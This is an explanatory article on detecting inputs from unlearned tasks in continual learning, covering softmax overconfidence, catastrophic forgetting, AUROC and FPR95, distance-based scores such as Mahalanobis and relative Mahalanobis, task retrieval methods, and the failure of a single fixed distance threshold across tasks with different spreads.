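# Detecting inputs from unseen tasks in continual learning: adaptive decision boundaries and fixed distance thresholds

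## Continual learning and the problem of inputs from tasks not yet learned

Continual learning trains one model on a sequence of tasks, with little or no access to the data from earlier tasks. The model keeps learning after deployment, so it receives inputs from tasks it has not yet learned as well as from those it has. Without a safeguard, it answers all of them as if they came from tasks it has learned.

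A common safeguard stores a compact description of each learned task, measures how far a new input lies from these descriptions, and flags the input if it falls outside a boundary. Designers can use the same distance threshold for every task, fit a boundary to each task or class, or revise the boundary as learning continues. Researchers call the general problem novelty detection or out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, where "distribution" means the range of data the model trained on. Inputs from learned tasks are known, or in-distribution, and all others are novel.

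An image classifier might first learn animals (cat and dog) and then, as a second task, vehicles (car and truck). If it is then given a photograph of a mushroom, the right answer for now is "none of these", though a later task may include mushrooms. A standard classifier has no way to give that answer.

### Why the classifier has to pick something

A neural-network classifier has two parts, which Gupta, Balia and colleagues (2025) write as separate functions in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Continual Learning*. A feature extractor turns an image into a list of numbers, the feature vector, and a classification head turns that vector into one raw score per class. Training tends to place the feature vectors of images from the same class close together, so cats and trucks can be pictured as two separate clouds of points in a space that often has several hundred dimensions.

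The last step, the softmax, converts the raw scores into probabilities that always add up to 100%. It raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results for all classes. If the mushroom gets raw scores of 2 for cat, 0.5 for dog, 0 for car and −1 for truck, the softmax gives cat 71%. If every raw score were 5 lower, as might happen if nothing in the picture matched any class, cat would still get 71%. The softmax depends only on the differences between the scores, so it discards their overall level, which might have been a sign that the picture was strange.

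In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a network that classifies handwritten digits, and the network assigned an average probability of 91% to its predicted digit.

### Forgetting, and whether the system knows the task

Continual learning is best known for a separate problem, which is that networks can forget earlier tasks when they learn new ones. If a network that has learned to recognize cats and dogs is then trained on vehicles alone, the training changes the weights that encoded the animals, and the network may quickly lose almost all its ability to recognize them. According to *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024), Hinton and colleagues guessed in 1986 that the many small weight changes would mostly cancel out. McCloskey and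 Cohen in 1989 and Ratcliff in 1990 showed that they do not, and the problem has been called "catastrophic forgetting" ever since. The cause is not a lack of capacity, since the same network learns both tasks if the training mixes them.

How much a system appears to forget depends on whether it is told at test time which task an input comes from. In task-incremental learning it is told, so if it knows the input is an animal, it may only have to choose between cat and dog. In class-incremental learning, new classes arrive in batches and the system must choose among all the classes learned so far without being told the task. Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022), in *Three types of incremental learning*, tested both settings on handwritten digits split into five tasks of two digits each. A network trained on the tasks in order, with no protection against forgetting, scored 84% when it was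 told the task and 20% when it was not, which is the score it would get by recognising only the last two digits. A network trained on all the tasks at once scored 98% without being told the task.

A standard remedy, elastic weight consolidation, penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. It raised the first score to 99% but left the second at 21%. Protecting old knowledge was not enough, because a network that has learned to tell 0 from 1, and later 2 from 3, has never had to tell 1 from 2. Replay keeps some old examples and mixes them into later training, so the network can learn that distinction too. With 100 stored examples per digit, replay raised the second score to 89%.

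### The detection rule and its two errors

Designers add a score and a cut-off so that the classifier can answer "none of these". Udayangani, Salim and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Continual Learning*, describe the usual rule, in which the classifier computes a score $S(x)$ that is higher for more familiar inputs, then treats $x$ as known if $S(x) \geq \eta$, where $\eta$ is the cut-off, and as novel otherwise. The score may be the largest softmax probability, or it may be based on the distance between the input's feature vector and the nearest stored class. One option is the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how widely a class spreads in each direction. Larger distances mean less familiar inputs, so the inequality is reversed when the score is a distance.

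The rule can let the mushroom through as a cat, which is a false acceptance, or flag an ordinary cat as something new, which is a false rejection. Raising $\eta$ reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections, and which error is worse depends on the use. Aljundi, Olmeda Reino and colleagues (2021), in *Continual Novelty Detection*, imagine a driving system that has learned cars and pedestrians and then encounters a bicycle. The system should treat the bicycle as neither, and once it has flagged enough bicycles, people can label the pictures and train it on cyclists.

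*Out-Of-Distribution Detection In Unsupervised Continual Learning* (He and Zhu, 2022) is an early formulation of the detection problem for continual learning from unlabelled data. Aljundi and colleagues had formulated it for labelled training the year before. Earlier methods for unsupervised continual learning assumed that all incoming data belonged to new classes, so they falsely rejected every input from a class the model had already learned. A food-recognition app built that way would treat a user's hundredth photograph of pizza as a new dish.

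### AUROC and FPR95

Nearly all the experiments use the same two measures. For example, four known images might have familiarity scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.75 and 0.4, and two images of mushrooms might have scores of 0.7 and 0.3.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random known input scores as more familiar than a random novel one. In seven of the eight pairs of a known image and a mushroom, the known image scores higher. In the other pair, the known image scores 0.4 and the mushroom 0.7. The AUROC is therefore 87.5%, compared with 50% for guessing.

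FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, is the share of novel inputs accepted when the cut-off keeps 95% of known inputs. With only four known images, keeping 95% means keeping all four, so the cut-off must drop to 0.4. One of the two mushrooms is then accepted, so FPR95 is 50%. Without the known image that scored 0.4, an odd-looking cat, the AUROC would be 100% and FPR95 would be 0%.

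That definition counts known inputs as the "positive" class, as He and Zhu do. Other papers count novel inputs as positive. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018), FPR95 is the share of known inputs that raise a false alarm when the detector catches 95% of the novel ones. On the same six scores, catching both mushrooms means flagging every image that scores 0.7 or lower, which wrongly flags one of the four known images, or 25%. The same detector therefore has an FPR95 of 50% under the first definition and 25% under the second. AUROC is the same under both because, as Hendrycks and Gimpel point out, swapping the labels and reversing the scores leaves it unchanged.

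Neither measure tests a cut-off that a system chose in advance. AUROC uses no cut-off, and the evaluator sets the one for FPR95 afterwards, using the test scores. Adding 0.2 to all six scores above would leave both measures unchanged, but a system that had earlier stored a cut-off of 0.6 would now accept both the odd cat and the better-scoring mushroom. Good results on these measures are therefore evidence that the score ranks inputs well, but not that anyone can put the boundary in the right place.

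The noise experiment shows that probabilities can be useless as measures of confidence and still separate noise from genuine digits. Noise got an average probability of 91%, but genuine digits tended to score higher, with an AUROC of 90% between the two.

### The usual test, in which novel things become known

Experimenters usually split the classes of one dataset into tasks. After the model learns task *t*, test images from tasks 1 to *t* count as known and images from later tasks count as novel. When the model learns the next task, that task's images become known too. In the running case, flagging a photograph of a truck is correct after the first task, but flagging the same photograph after the second is a false rejection.

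Papers that use the same terms differ in which classes they count as novel. Gupta and colleagues count the classes from all later tasks. With 100 classes split evenly into ten tasks, there are 10 known classes and 90 novel ones after the first task, and 90 known and 10 novel after the ninth. He and Zhu, and later Udayangani and colleagues, count only the classes from the next task, so there are always 10 novel classes. Average AUROCs from the two protocols are therefore not directly comparable.

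Researchers differ on how to count an image of a cat that the model once classified correctly but now gets wrong. He and Zhu count it as known because it comes from a learned task. Aljundi and colleagues count only correctly classified images as known and put this one in a third group, "forgotten". Flagging the image is therefore a mistake under He and Zhu's scheme but arguably useful under the other, since the model's answer would have been wrong anyway.

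This test is fairly hard because the novel images come from the same dataset as the known ones. Aljundi and colleagues complain that much earlier work trained on one dataset and used another as the novel data, so a detector could exploit differences between the datasets without recognising a new kind of object.

Detection scores are modest. He and Zhu tested on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs in 100 classes, adding five classes at a time. Using the largest softmax probability as the score gave an average AUROC of 68%. Their own method, which corrects the network's bias towards recent classes and then increases the difference in confidence between known and novel images, reached 75%. Its FPR95 was 79%, so a cut-off that kept 95% of known images also accepted about four in five novel ones. Udayangani and colleagues, building on a large pre-trained network, report an AUROC of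 86% and an FPR95 of 49% on photographs of 200 bird species split into five tasks. At that cut-off, nearly half of either the known or the novel images are misclassified, depending on which group counts as positive. The two results are four years apart, but the datasets and networks differ too much for the comparison to measure progress.

### Why class-incremental learning already needs detection

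So far detection looks like an extra that one bolts on to a finished classifier. Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning*, proved that a form of it is already part of class-incremental learning. They start from a factorisation:

$$P(\text{cat}) = P(\text{cat} \mid \text{animal task}) \times P(\text{animal task})$$

Suppose a system assigns an 80% probability that a picture comes from the animal task and, if it does, a 90% probability that it shows a cat. The probability that the picture shows a cat is then 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. Estimating the probability within a known task is the task-incremental problem, on which existing methods do well. In class-incremental learning, the system must also estimate the probability of the task, because inputs come without task labels.

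Their theorems measure error by cross-entropy, which here is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right answer, so a perfect prediction has zero error. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so if the error within the task is at most $\epsilon$ and the error in identifying the task is at most $\delta$, the total error is at most $\epsilon + \delta$.

Task identification can be reduced to detection if each task has its own detector, which estimates the probability that an input belongs to that task. A good task identifier provides good detectors, because its probability for "animal" can serve as the animal detector's output. Detectors can also be combined into a task identifier by dividing each one's output by the sum of all the outputs, and the identifier's error goes to zero as the detectors' errors do. Kim and colleagues also prove the converse of the whole result,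 that any class-incremental model with low error implies a good within-task classifier and a good detector for every task, which is why they call these conditions "necessary and sufficient".

The guarantee weakens as tasks accumulate, though, even when each detector does well on its own. Suppose every detector puts 90% on the correct answer. With two tasks, the right one scores 0.9 and the wrong one 0.1, so the right task's share of the total is 90%. With ten tasks, the nine wrong ones score 0.1 each, or 0.9 together, so the right task's share falls to 50%.

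The proof assumes that classes and tasks do not overlap, and it concerns a model that has finished training. By its own account, the paper sets out what a good system must achieve but not how to achieve it. A follow-up, *Learnability and Algorithm for Continual Learning* (2023), examines whether class-incremental learning is learnable, and its proof has to assume that OOD detection is learnable. Van de Ven and colleagues also cite work from 2021 for both the split into two factors and the link to OOD detection, so the idea was already circulating and the paper's new contribution was the bounds.

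The experiments mostly fit the theory. Kim and colleagues applied ODIN, a detection method that adjusts the inputs and outputs of a trained network, to nine continual-learning systems on CIFAR-100. In eight of the nine, classification accuracy moved in the same direction as the AUROC, though often by very little. CSI, a detection method that changes the training itself, produced a much larger gain. In one system, AUROC rose from 78% to 85% and accuracy from 41% to 63%. That comparison is less clean because accuracy within each task also rose, from 84% to 92%, and better detection does not explain that rise.

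The 2022 theorem covers only telling learned tasks apart, such as animals from vehicles, so it doesn't cover the mushroom, which belongs to neither. Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Open-World Continual Learning*, call this closed-world detection and extend the result by adding a pseudo-task, "none of the above". Suppose the animal detector gives the mushroom 0.2 and the vehicle detector gives it 0.1. The closed-world rule divides each score by their sum, which gives "animal" a probability of 67%. The extended rule adds a score for "none of the above", which is the chance that both detectors are right to reject the mushroom, 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Including this score in the sum gives "none of the above" a probability of 71%.

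Identifying which learned task an input belongs to and detecting inputs from unlearned tasks also call for different designs. *Class Incremental Learning via Likelihood Ratio Based Task Prediction* (Lin, Shao and colleagues, 2023) argues that an ordinary out-of-distribution (OOD) detector is a poor choice for identifying the task, since the system can also draw on replayed examples and on the other tasks it has learned. It has no such information about tasks it has not yet learned. A good classifier is also not necessarily good at detecting inputs from those tasks. When Gupta and colleagues tested detectors against later tasks on CIFAR-100, a system with an average accuracy of about 45% during training separated known from novel images better than one with about 60%.

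## Representing learned tasks and measuring distance to them

Task identification and novelty detection usually use the same stored summaries of learned tasks. After training on a task, the system runs the task's images through the feature extractor, summarises the resulting feature vectors and deletes the images. A summary can range from one average vector per class to the full list of vectors. For each new input, the system computes a feature vector $z$ and compares it with every summary.

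*The Geometry Is the Memory* (Heidari, Veasey and Tepper, 2026) reports the storage sizes below for ContLoRA, a continual learner for images. It combines a frozen pre-trained network, which turns each image into 768 numbers, with one LoRA adapter (a small set of added weights) per task. The sizes are for CIFAR-100 split into 20 tasks of five classes, with each number stored in four bytes.

### Distance and angle to a prototype

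The cheapest summary is the prototype, the average feature vector $\mu_c$ of class $c$. The distance score is the ordinary Euclidean distance to the nearest one:

$$d_E(z) = \min_c \lVert z - \mu_c \rVert$$

Prototypes take up 15 KB per task. Measuring distance to them this way assumes that every class spreads equally in all directions and that all classes spread by the same amount, so that a given distance means the same for every class and direction. Storing one prototype per task instead of one per class would save more space, but if the task were to classify animals, the average would lie somewhere between the cats and the dogs, where there may be no animals.

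Cosine similarity uses the same prototypes but compares only directions:

$$\cos(z, \mu_c) = \frac{z \cdot \mu_c}{\lVert z \rVert \, \lVert \mu_c \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity gives the same ranking as Euclidean distance after scaling every vector to length 1, since the squared distance is then $2 - 2\cos(z, \mu_c)$. It treats length as uninformative, so an input that points exactly along the cat prototype gets a perfect score of 1 even if its feature vector is only a tenth as long. Ignoring length can make detection worse. Liu and Qin (2025), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Through the Lens of Neural Collapse*, report that the features of known inputs tend to lie farther from the origin than those of novel ones, and their detector uses length as an extra filter.

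### Mahalanobis distance and the shared covariance

The Mahalanobis distance from an input to class $c$ is

$$d_M(z, c) = \sqrt{(z - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z - \mu_c)}$$

The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. If the features vary independently, the formula divides each deviation by that feature's standard deviation before combining the results.

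For a task centred at (0,0) with standard deviations of 1 along the first axis and 3 along the second, the inputs (0,3) and (3,0) are both at Euclidean distance 3 from the centre. The input (0,3) is one standard deviation away along the wide axis, so its Mahalanobis distance is 3/3 = 1. The input (3,0) is three standard deviations away along the narrow axis, so its Mahalanobis distance is 3/1 = 3. A Mahalanobis cut-off of 2 accepts (0,3) and flags (3,0), while no Euclidean cut-off can separate them.

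Distances are larger than these with real features. If $\Sigma$ is accurate, the average squared distance from a class's members to their prototype equals the number of dimensions, so with 768 dimensions a typical cat lies about $\sqrt{768} \approx 28$ units from the cat prototype.

The covariance matrix takes more memory than the prototypes. It is symmetric and 768 by 768, so it has 295,296 distinct entries and takes up 1.18 MB. It is also hard to estimate. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, and 500 vectors can vary around their mean in at most 499 directions, so the covariance matrix of a single class has no inverse without some correction.

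The usual solution is to share one covariance matrix among classes. The system subtracts each class's mean, pools the deviations and estimates the matrix from all of them. ContLoRA pools over every class learned so far, then blends in 10% of a covariance that is equal in all directions to keep the inverse stable. TPL, the task-identification method of Lin and colleagues, uses a separate matrix for each task, shared among that task's classes. Sharing a matrix assumes that the pooled classes vary in the same ways, even classes as different as cats and trucks.

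Sharing one covariance across classes can improve classification but worsen the detection of novel tasks, compared with using plain prototypes. Momeni, Xiao and Liu (2026), in *Continual Out-of-Distribution Detection with Analytic Neural Collapse*, compared several scores on four image datasets, each split into ten tasks, with all later tasks counted as novel. On features from DINO, a network pre-trained without labels, the shared covariance had an average AUROC of 69.7%, plain prototypes 72.2%, and FeCAM, which fits a covariance to each class, 74.7%. The shared covariance was the most accurate of the three at classifying images from learned classes, with a final accuracy of 77.3%, compared with 70.2% for FeCAM and 63.4% for prototypes.

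A small replay buffer also limits the covariance estimate, because 20 stored images of a class show at most 19 directions of variation. *Asymptotic analysis of shallow and deep forgetting in replay with Neural Collapse* (2025) attributes some forgetting to this shortage. Small buffers give covariances with missing directions and class means that are too large in norm, so a classifier fitted to them misses the true boundaries between classes. A Mahalanobis distance computed from the same buffer would be affected by the same errors, although the paper's analysis concerns classifiers.

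### Mixtures, neighbours and reconstruction error

A class may consist of several clumps, such as cats photographed indoors and outdoors. A Gaussian mixture describes a task as a weighted sum of $K$ bell-shaped clouds:

$$p_j(z) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k \, \mathcal{N}(z;\, m_k, \Sigma_k)$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the weight of cloud $k$, $m_k$ its centre and $\Sigma_k$ its covariance. The score is the density $p_j(z)$, or likelihood, which is higher for more familiar inputs. The mixtures that Heidari and colleagues tested have 100 clouds per task and need no class labels. They treat features as independent within each cloud, which reduces storage to 615 KB per task but ignores any correlations between features.

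The 100-cloud mixtures are more flexible, but they identified learned tasks less accurately than ContLoRA's default description, a simpler mixture with one cloud per class, all sharing one covariance. The default ranked the correct task first for 88.0% of CIFAR-100 images, against 83.4% for the 100-cloud mixtures. On ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of 200 kinds of object, the figures were 69.7% and 46.7%. For all 20 CIFAR-100 tasks, the default also needed about an eighth of the storage, 1.49 MB against 12.3 MB.

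Nearest-neighbour scoring makes no assumption about shape. It scales all vectors to length 1 and measures the distance to the $k$-th closest stored example:

$$S_{k\text{NN}}(z) = -\lVert \hat{z} - \hat{z}_{(k)} \rVert$$

The hats mark scaled vectors, and $\hat{z}_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th neighbour. If that neighbour is close, the region is densely populated and the input is familiar. The method needs enough stored examples to show where the dense regions are. Keeping every training vector takes 7.7 MB per task, or 154 MB for all of CIFAR-100, so the description is no longer compact.

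Nearest-neighbour detection works much less well when it has only replayed examples to compare against. Lin and colleagues applied 20 detection methods to a continual learner and measured how well each task's model distinguished its own classes from those of the other tasks. Averaged over five benchmarks, nearest neighbours had an AUROC of 84.6%, compared with 87.4% for Mahalanobis distance and 91.0% for ViM, which combines features with the classifier's raw scores. Lin and colleagues attribute the lower score to the small replay buffer, since nearest neighbours had been among the best methods in ordinary OOD detection.

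An autoencoder replaces stored vectors with a small trained network. An encoder $E_j$ compresses the input, a decoder $D_j$ tries to restore it, and the score is the error that remains:

$$e_j(x) = \lVert x - D_j(E_j(x)) \rVert^2$$

The system stores the weights of one autoencoder per task, as does Expert Gate, a 2017 system that uses its autoencoders to choose among tasks. The method assumes that an autoencoder trained on animals will reconstruct other things badly. Training does not enforce this, and an autoencoder with enough capacity may reconstruct a mushroom quite well.

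A linear version keeps the main directions in which the known features vary and measures how much of the input lies outside them. In tests by Momeni and colleagues on DINO features, its average AUROC was 64.7%, lower than that of plain prototypes.

### Why a high likelihood can mislead

The likelihood of an input's features under one task measures how common they are in that task, but not whether another explanation fits them better. Lin and colleagues illustrate this with two one-dimensional tasks centred at 0, a wide one with a standard deviation of 1 and a narrow one with a standard deviation of 0.1. Under the wide task, an input at 0 has a higher likelihood than an input at 1. But the density at 0 is ten times higher under the narrow task, so an input there more probably belongs to the narrow task. At 1, the narrow task's density is almost zero, so an input there almost certainly belongs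 to the wide task. Ranking the two inputs by their likelihood under the wide task alone therefore puts the one less likely to belong to it first.

Detecting novel inputs brings a further difficulty, because the system must compare different inputs with each other as well as different tasks for one input. Expanding the squared Mahalanobis distance shows where the trouble comes from:

$$d_M(z,c)^2 = z^\top \Sigma^{-1} z \;-\; 2\mu_c^\top \Sigma^{-1} z \;+\; \mu_c^\top \Sigma^{-1} \mu_c$$

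With a shared covariance, the first term is the same for every class, so it cancels when the system picks the best-fitting task for an input. The term can still differ between inputs, and it may be large simply because a picture is blurred or oddly lit.

Suppose a blurred cat has a log-likelihood of −900 under the animal task and −920 under the vehicle task, while a sharp photograph of a mushroom has log-likelihoods of −850 and −852, respectively. By raw likelihood, the mushroom looks more familiar than the cat. But the cat fits the animal task better than the vehicle task by 20 units, while the mushroom fits both poorly, with a difference of only 2.

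### Comparing a task with a background

Corrections for this problem subtract a background score, so that whatever makes an input unusual under every description drops out.

Relative Mahalanobis distance fits one extra Gaussian to all the known data together, ignoring classes, and subtracts the squared distance to it:

$$d_{\text{rel}}(z,c) = d_M(z,c)^2 - d_0(z)^2$$

The system must store a global mean and covariance as well as the class statistics. In the earlier example, suppose that all the known data together are also centred at (0,0), with standard deviations of 4 and 3. The inputs (3,0) and (0,9) both lie at Mahalanobis distance 3 from the task. Subtracting the squared background distance from the squared task distance leaves 9 − 0.56 = 8.4 for (3,0) but 9 − 9 = 0 for (0,9). The classes differ only along the first axis, so an unusual position along the second gives no information about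 the class.

However, subtracting a background can hide inputs that are unusual in ways unrelated to the differences between known classes. For example, an input at (0,30) also scores 0, although it is ten standard deviations from anything the system has learned.

TPL uses the other learned tasks as the background. Lin and colleagues treat each task $t$ as a hypothesis to test against the alternative that the input comes from some other learned task. A standard result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, says that the best test for a given rate of false alarms compares the ratio of the two densities with a cut-off:

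$$\text{reject task } t \text{ if } \; \frac{p_t(x)}{p_{t^c}(x)} < \lambda_0$$

Here $p_{t^c}$ is the density of all learned tasks except $t$. Lin and colleagues prove that the same ratio also gives the highest possible AUROC between task $t$ and the rest. A continual learner does not know either density exactly, so TPL substitutes scores that are easier to compute:

$$S_{\text{LR}}^{(t)}(x) = \frac{\alpha}{\min_c d_M(x,c)^2} + d_{k\text{NN}}(x, \text{replay from other tasks})$$

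The score is high if the input is close to a class of task $t$ and far from the replayed examples of other tasks. The factor $\alpha$ puts these two parts on a similar scale. The first part uses Mahalanobis distance because it needs no old images. The second uses nearest neighbours because they worked better and the system already has the replayed examples. The optimality proof applies to the true densities and does not automatically extend to the distances that replace them.

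TPL then combines this score with the classifier's largest raw score. Averaged over five benchmarks, the ratio alone raised final accuracy from 63% to 71%, the largest raw score alone raised it to 69%, and the two together raised it to 76%. Halving the replay buffer lowered accuracy by less than one point. These gains are all in classifying images from learned tasks. The proof does not cover the mushroom, because it comes from neither of the two distributions in the test.

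### ContLoRA's centred score and its test on unseen classes

ContLoRA's correction needs neither replay nor an extra Gaussian, since it reuses the densities already stored for choosing adapters. With $t$ learned tasks and $\text{LL}_j(x)$ as the log-likelihood of input $x$ under task $j$, the competitor-centred score is

$$\Lambda_j(x) = \text{LL}_j(x) - \frac{1}{t-1} \sum_{q \neq j} \text{LL}_q(x)$$

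The detector uses the largest $\Lambda_j$ as its score, and a higher score means a more familiar input. In the example above, the blurred cat scores 20 and the mushroom 2, so the cat is correctly ranked as more familiar. Centring never changes which task ranks first for a given input, so it doesn't affect the choice of adapter. Centring requires at least two learned tasks.

Heidari and colleagues also work out when centring reduces noise. If the log-likelihoods under different tasks all have variance $\sigma^2$ and a correlation of $\rho$ with each other, then

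$$\text{Var}(\Lambda_j) = \sigma^2 \, \frac{t(1-\rho)}{t-1}$$

The variance after centring is below $\sigma^2$ only if $\rho > 1/t$. With 16 tasks and a correlation of 0.9, it falls to about 11% of its original value. Lower variance does not guarantee better detection, because centring could also shrink the difference between known and novel inputs, and this effect has to be measured.

The measurement used the frozen network without adapters. On CIFAR-100, the classes in the first 16 of 20 tasks were treated as known and the remaining 20 classes as novel. On ImageNet-R, 160 classes were known and 40 were novel. The detector scored the test images of both groups for each of five random class orders. The false positives in FPR95 are novel images that the detector accepts.

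| Score | CIFAR-100 AUROC (%) | CIFAR-100 FPR95 (%) | ImageNet-R AUROC (%) | ImageNet-R FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours (k = 50) | 71.8 | 86.1 | 53.5 | 93.0 |
| Mahalanobis, shared covariance | 72.2 | 76.6 | 59.6 | 89.3 |
| Highest task likelihood (mixtures) | 75.6 | 73.8 | 60.5 | 90.9 |
| Competitor-centred likelihood | 85.7 | 66.5 | 66.0 | 89.8 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 88.7 | 55.2 | 76.8 | 79.8 |
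| Energy | 89.5 | 53.1 | 74.3 | 88.4 |

Centring raised AUROC by about 10 points on CIFAR-100 and 5.5 on ImageNet-R, but relative Mahalanobis distance did better on both. It also beat plain Mahalanobis distance by about 17 points on each dataset, which is the clearest evidence for subtracting a background because the two scores differ only in that subtraction. The comparison between relative Mahalanobis and the centred score is harder to interpret because relative Mahalanobis also models each class, while the centred score models whole tasks.

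Energy is computed from the raw scores of a linear classifier trained on the known classes, not from a distance. It is the logarithm of the sum of $e$ raised to each raw score, so it keeps the overall level of the raw scores, which the softmax discards. Energy performed best on CIFAR-100, but its lead was well within the noise.

Nearest neighbours had the lowest AUROC on both datasets, and on ImageNet-R it was barely better than guessing. The detector kept every training vector, so a small replay buffer can't fully explain why it does poorly in continual learning.

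On ImageNet-R, every score had an FPR95 near or above 80%, so at least about four in five novel images were accepted as known. Centring improved the AUROC but changed FPR95 by only about one point. The experiment also measures the scores at only one point late in the sequence, when many classes are already known, so it does not show how their performance changes as tasks arrive.

### Moving the classes apart before measuring

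Better features can make even a simple distance work. When a network trains on all its classes until its error is close to zero, it shows neural collapse, in which the features of each class shrink towards their mean and the means spread out at equal angles from each other. With $C$ classes, the cosine between any two means is $-1/(C-1)$, so three means point 120 degrees apart. Prototypes suit this arrangement well, but continual training does not produce it, because learning new classes disturbs the old ones.

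Momeni and colleagues construct the arrangement by calculation. They briefly adapt a pre-trained network on the first task, freeze it, and pass its features through a fixed random layer with 5,000 outputs. They then choose a target point for each class, using the set of equally spaced points that lies closest to the original class means. Finally, ridge regression, a form of least squares that penalises large weights, finds the linear map that sends each image's random features $Z$ as near as possible to its class target $Y$:

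$$W = (Z^\top Z + \lambda I)^{-1} Z^\top Y$$

The system can fit the map to old classes without keeping their images. $Z^\top Z$ is a sum over images, so the system adds each new task's contribution and discards the data. It can compute $Z^\top Y$ from only the number of images in each class, their average random features and the current targets. When new classes arrive, the system recomputes all the targets and solves for $W$ again. It scores an input by its cosine similarity to the nearest target.

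Average AUROC across the four datasets rose from 72.2% with plain prototypes to 82.7%, but the gain varied widely between datasets. On CIFAR-100, AUROC rose only from 84.6% to 86.9%. On photographs of 196 car models, which a general-purpose network places close together, plain prototypes scored 58.7%. The random layer alone barely changed that score. Mapping each image to its original class mean gave 69.5%, and spacing the means equally gave 81.8%.

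The equal spacing may contribute less than this suggests. RanPAC, an earlier method with a random layer and ridge regression, reached an average of 80.4% using ordinary class labels as targets. Those labels, written as vectors with a single 1, are already at equal angles to each other, which may be why the new method's lead is small. The new method also still wrongly flagged an average of 70% of known images at a cut-off that caught 95% of novel ones.

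It is not especially compact either. With 100 classes, it adds about 33 million numbers, or 133 MB at four bytes each, which is close to the space needed to store every CIFAR-100 feature vector in ContLoRA's setting.

### Using distances to retrieve a task

Systems with a separate set of weights for each task must choose one set before they can classify an input. Several now choose by measuring distances to stored statistics instead of training a selector. *WAVE++* (Dao, Le and colleagues, 2025) does this to identify relations between entities in text, such as a person and the college where they study. It gives each task its own pool of prompts, which are small trained vectors that steer a frozen language model. For each pool, it stores the mean of every relation and one covariance per task, computed from the model's representations with that pool's prompts. Each pool's vote then goes to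 the task with the smallest Mahalanobis distance from the input.

A pool has no statistics for earlier tasks because their data were no longer available when it was trained. The unprompted model and the first pool cover every task, so they vote first. If they disagree, the system adds more votes. After ten tasks, this voting method picked the right task for 88.3% of inputs on FewRel, a standard relation dataset, compared with 85.4% for an earlier version with a trained selector. On a second dataset, TACRED, the figures were 84.8% and 79.2%.

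Distances can mislead if tasks have different covariances. Suppose one task is centred at 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and another at 4 with a standard deviation of 4. An input at 1 is one standard deviation from the first centre and only 0.75 from the second, so the distance rule assigns the input to the second task. But the first task's density at that point is about three times the second's. A full Gaussian likelihood corrects for this by penalising widely spread tasks, which the distance alone favours.

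*Continual Fine-Tuning with Provably Accurate and Parameter-Free Task Retrieval* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) derives conditions under which this kind of retrieval works. Its system, PROTEUS, trains a LoRA adapter for each task, reusing directions from earlier adapters and forcing new directions to be orthogonal to the old ones. It then fits a Gaussian mixture to the task's features, computed with that adapter, and determines the number of components from the data. At test time, it computes the input's features under each adapter and retrieves the adapter with the best-fitting component.

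Their error bound depends on how far inputs lie from the wrong clouds. In $d$ dimensions, an input's squared Mahalanobis distance to its own cloud averages $d$. To a wrong cloud it averages $(1+\delta)d$, where $\delta$ is the separation. With $n$ tasks of $\tau$ clouds each, the chance of retrieving the wrong task is roughly at most

$$n\tau \, e^{-O(\delta d)}$$

The bound grows in proportion to the number of tasks but shrinks exponentially as separation increases. High dimension also helps. With 768 dimensions, even $\delta = 0.1$ gives averages of 768 and 845. On CIFAR-100, the measured separation exceeded what the theory required for an error below 4%.

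PROTEUS retrieved the right task for 96.0% of ImageNet-R images, compared with 47.2% for the best of three systems with prompt selectors. Using the most recent adapter instead of the retrieved one cut classification accuracy from 82% to 57%. ContLoRA, which used features computed without adapters, scored 69.7% on the same dataset, also with ten tasks. The choice of features may explain part of the difference from PROTEUS, but the two systems also differ in other ways.

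Neither Le and colleagues nor Dao and colleagues tested inputs from unlearned tasks. The error bound assumes that every input comes from one of the stored clouds, so it does not cover an input from an unlearned task, such as a picture of a mushroom. PROTEUS would still retrieve the adapter whose cloud fit the picture best.

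## One fixed threshold for all tasks: where it works and where it fails

A system needs a distance cut-off to reject the mushroom instead of sending it to the nearest adapter. The simplest option is a fixed threshold, one number that applies to every task and stays the same as new tasks arrive.

Designers choose the fixed threshold in several ways. Some try a few values and keep the one that works best. Others use held-out known inputs and set the threshold so that 95% of them fall inside it or, more cautiously, at the largest score any of them gets. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) uses that maximum for one of its eight detectors of abnormal conditions in reinforcement learning. A designer who has sample novel inputs can choose the threshold that best separates them from the known ones.

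In continual learning, only the first task's data is available at the start, so a designer may set the threshold using that data and then keep it fixed. Similarly, an early method for recognising new classes, the Nearest Non-Outlier algorithm from Bendale and Boult's *Towards Open World Recognition* (2014), learned its distance measure from an initial set of classes. *Online Open World Recognition* (2016) extended the algorithm so that both the distance measure and the rejection threshold change as data come in.

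A single threshold makes sense only if a given distance means the same thing in every task, which requires each task's data to have about the same spread.

### Two tasks with different spreads

Suppose the distance from an image to its nearest prototype is normally distributed within each task, with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 0.5 for task A, and a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 1 for task B.

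A designer who calibrates on A might choose a cut-off of 5, two standard deviations above A's average, which accepts 97.7% of A. This cut-off is also three standard deviations below B's average, so the system accepts only about 0.1% of B and flags the rest as novel, even though it has learned B. A cut-off of 10 accepts 97.7% of B, but it is 12 standard deviations above A's average. A mushroom at distance 7 from an A prototype would be accepted as an A, although almost no real A lies beyond 6. If the designer calibrates only on the first task, the order of the tasks determines which of the two errors the system makes.

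A compromise cut-off doesn't help much. A cut-off of 6.5 is five standard deviations above A's average and still accepts only 7% of B. Calibrating on both tasks together hides the problem. If half the images come from each task, the cut-off that keeps 95% of all images is about 9.3, which keeps all of A and 90% of B.

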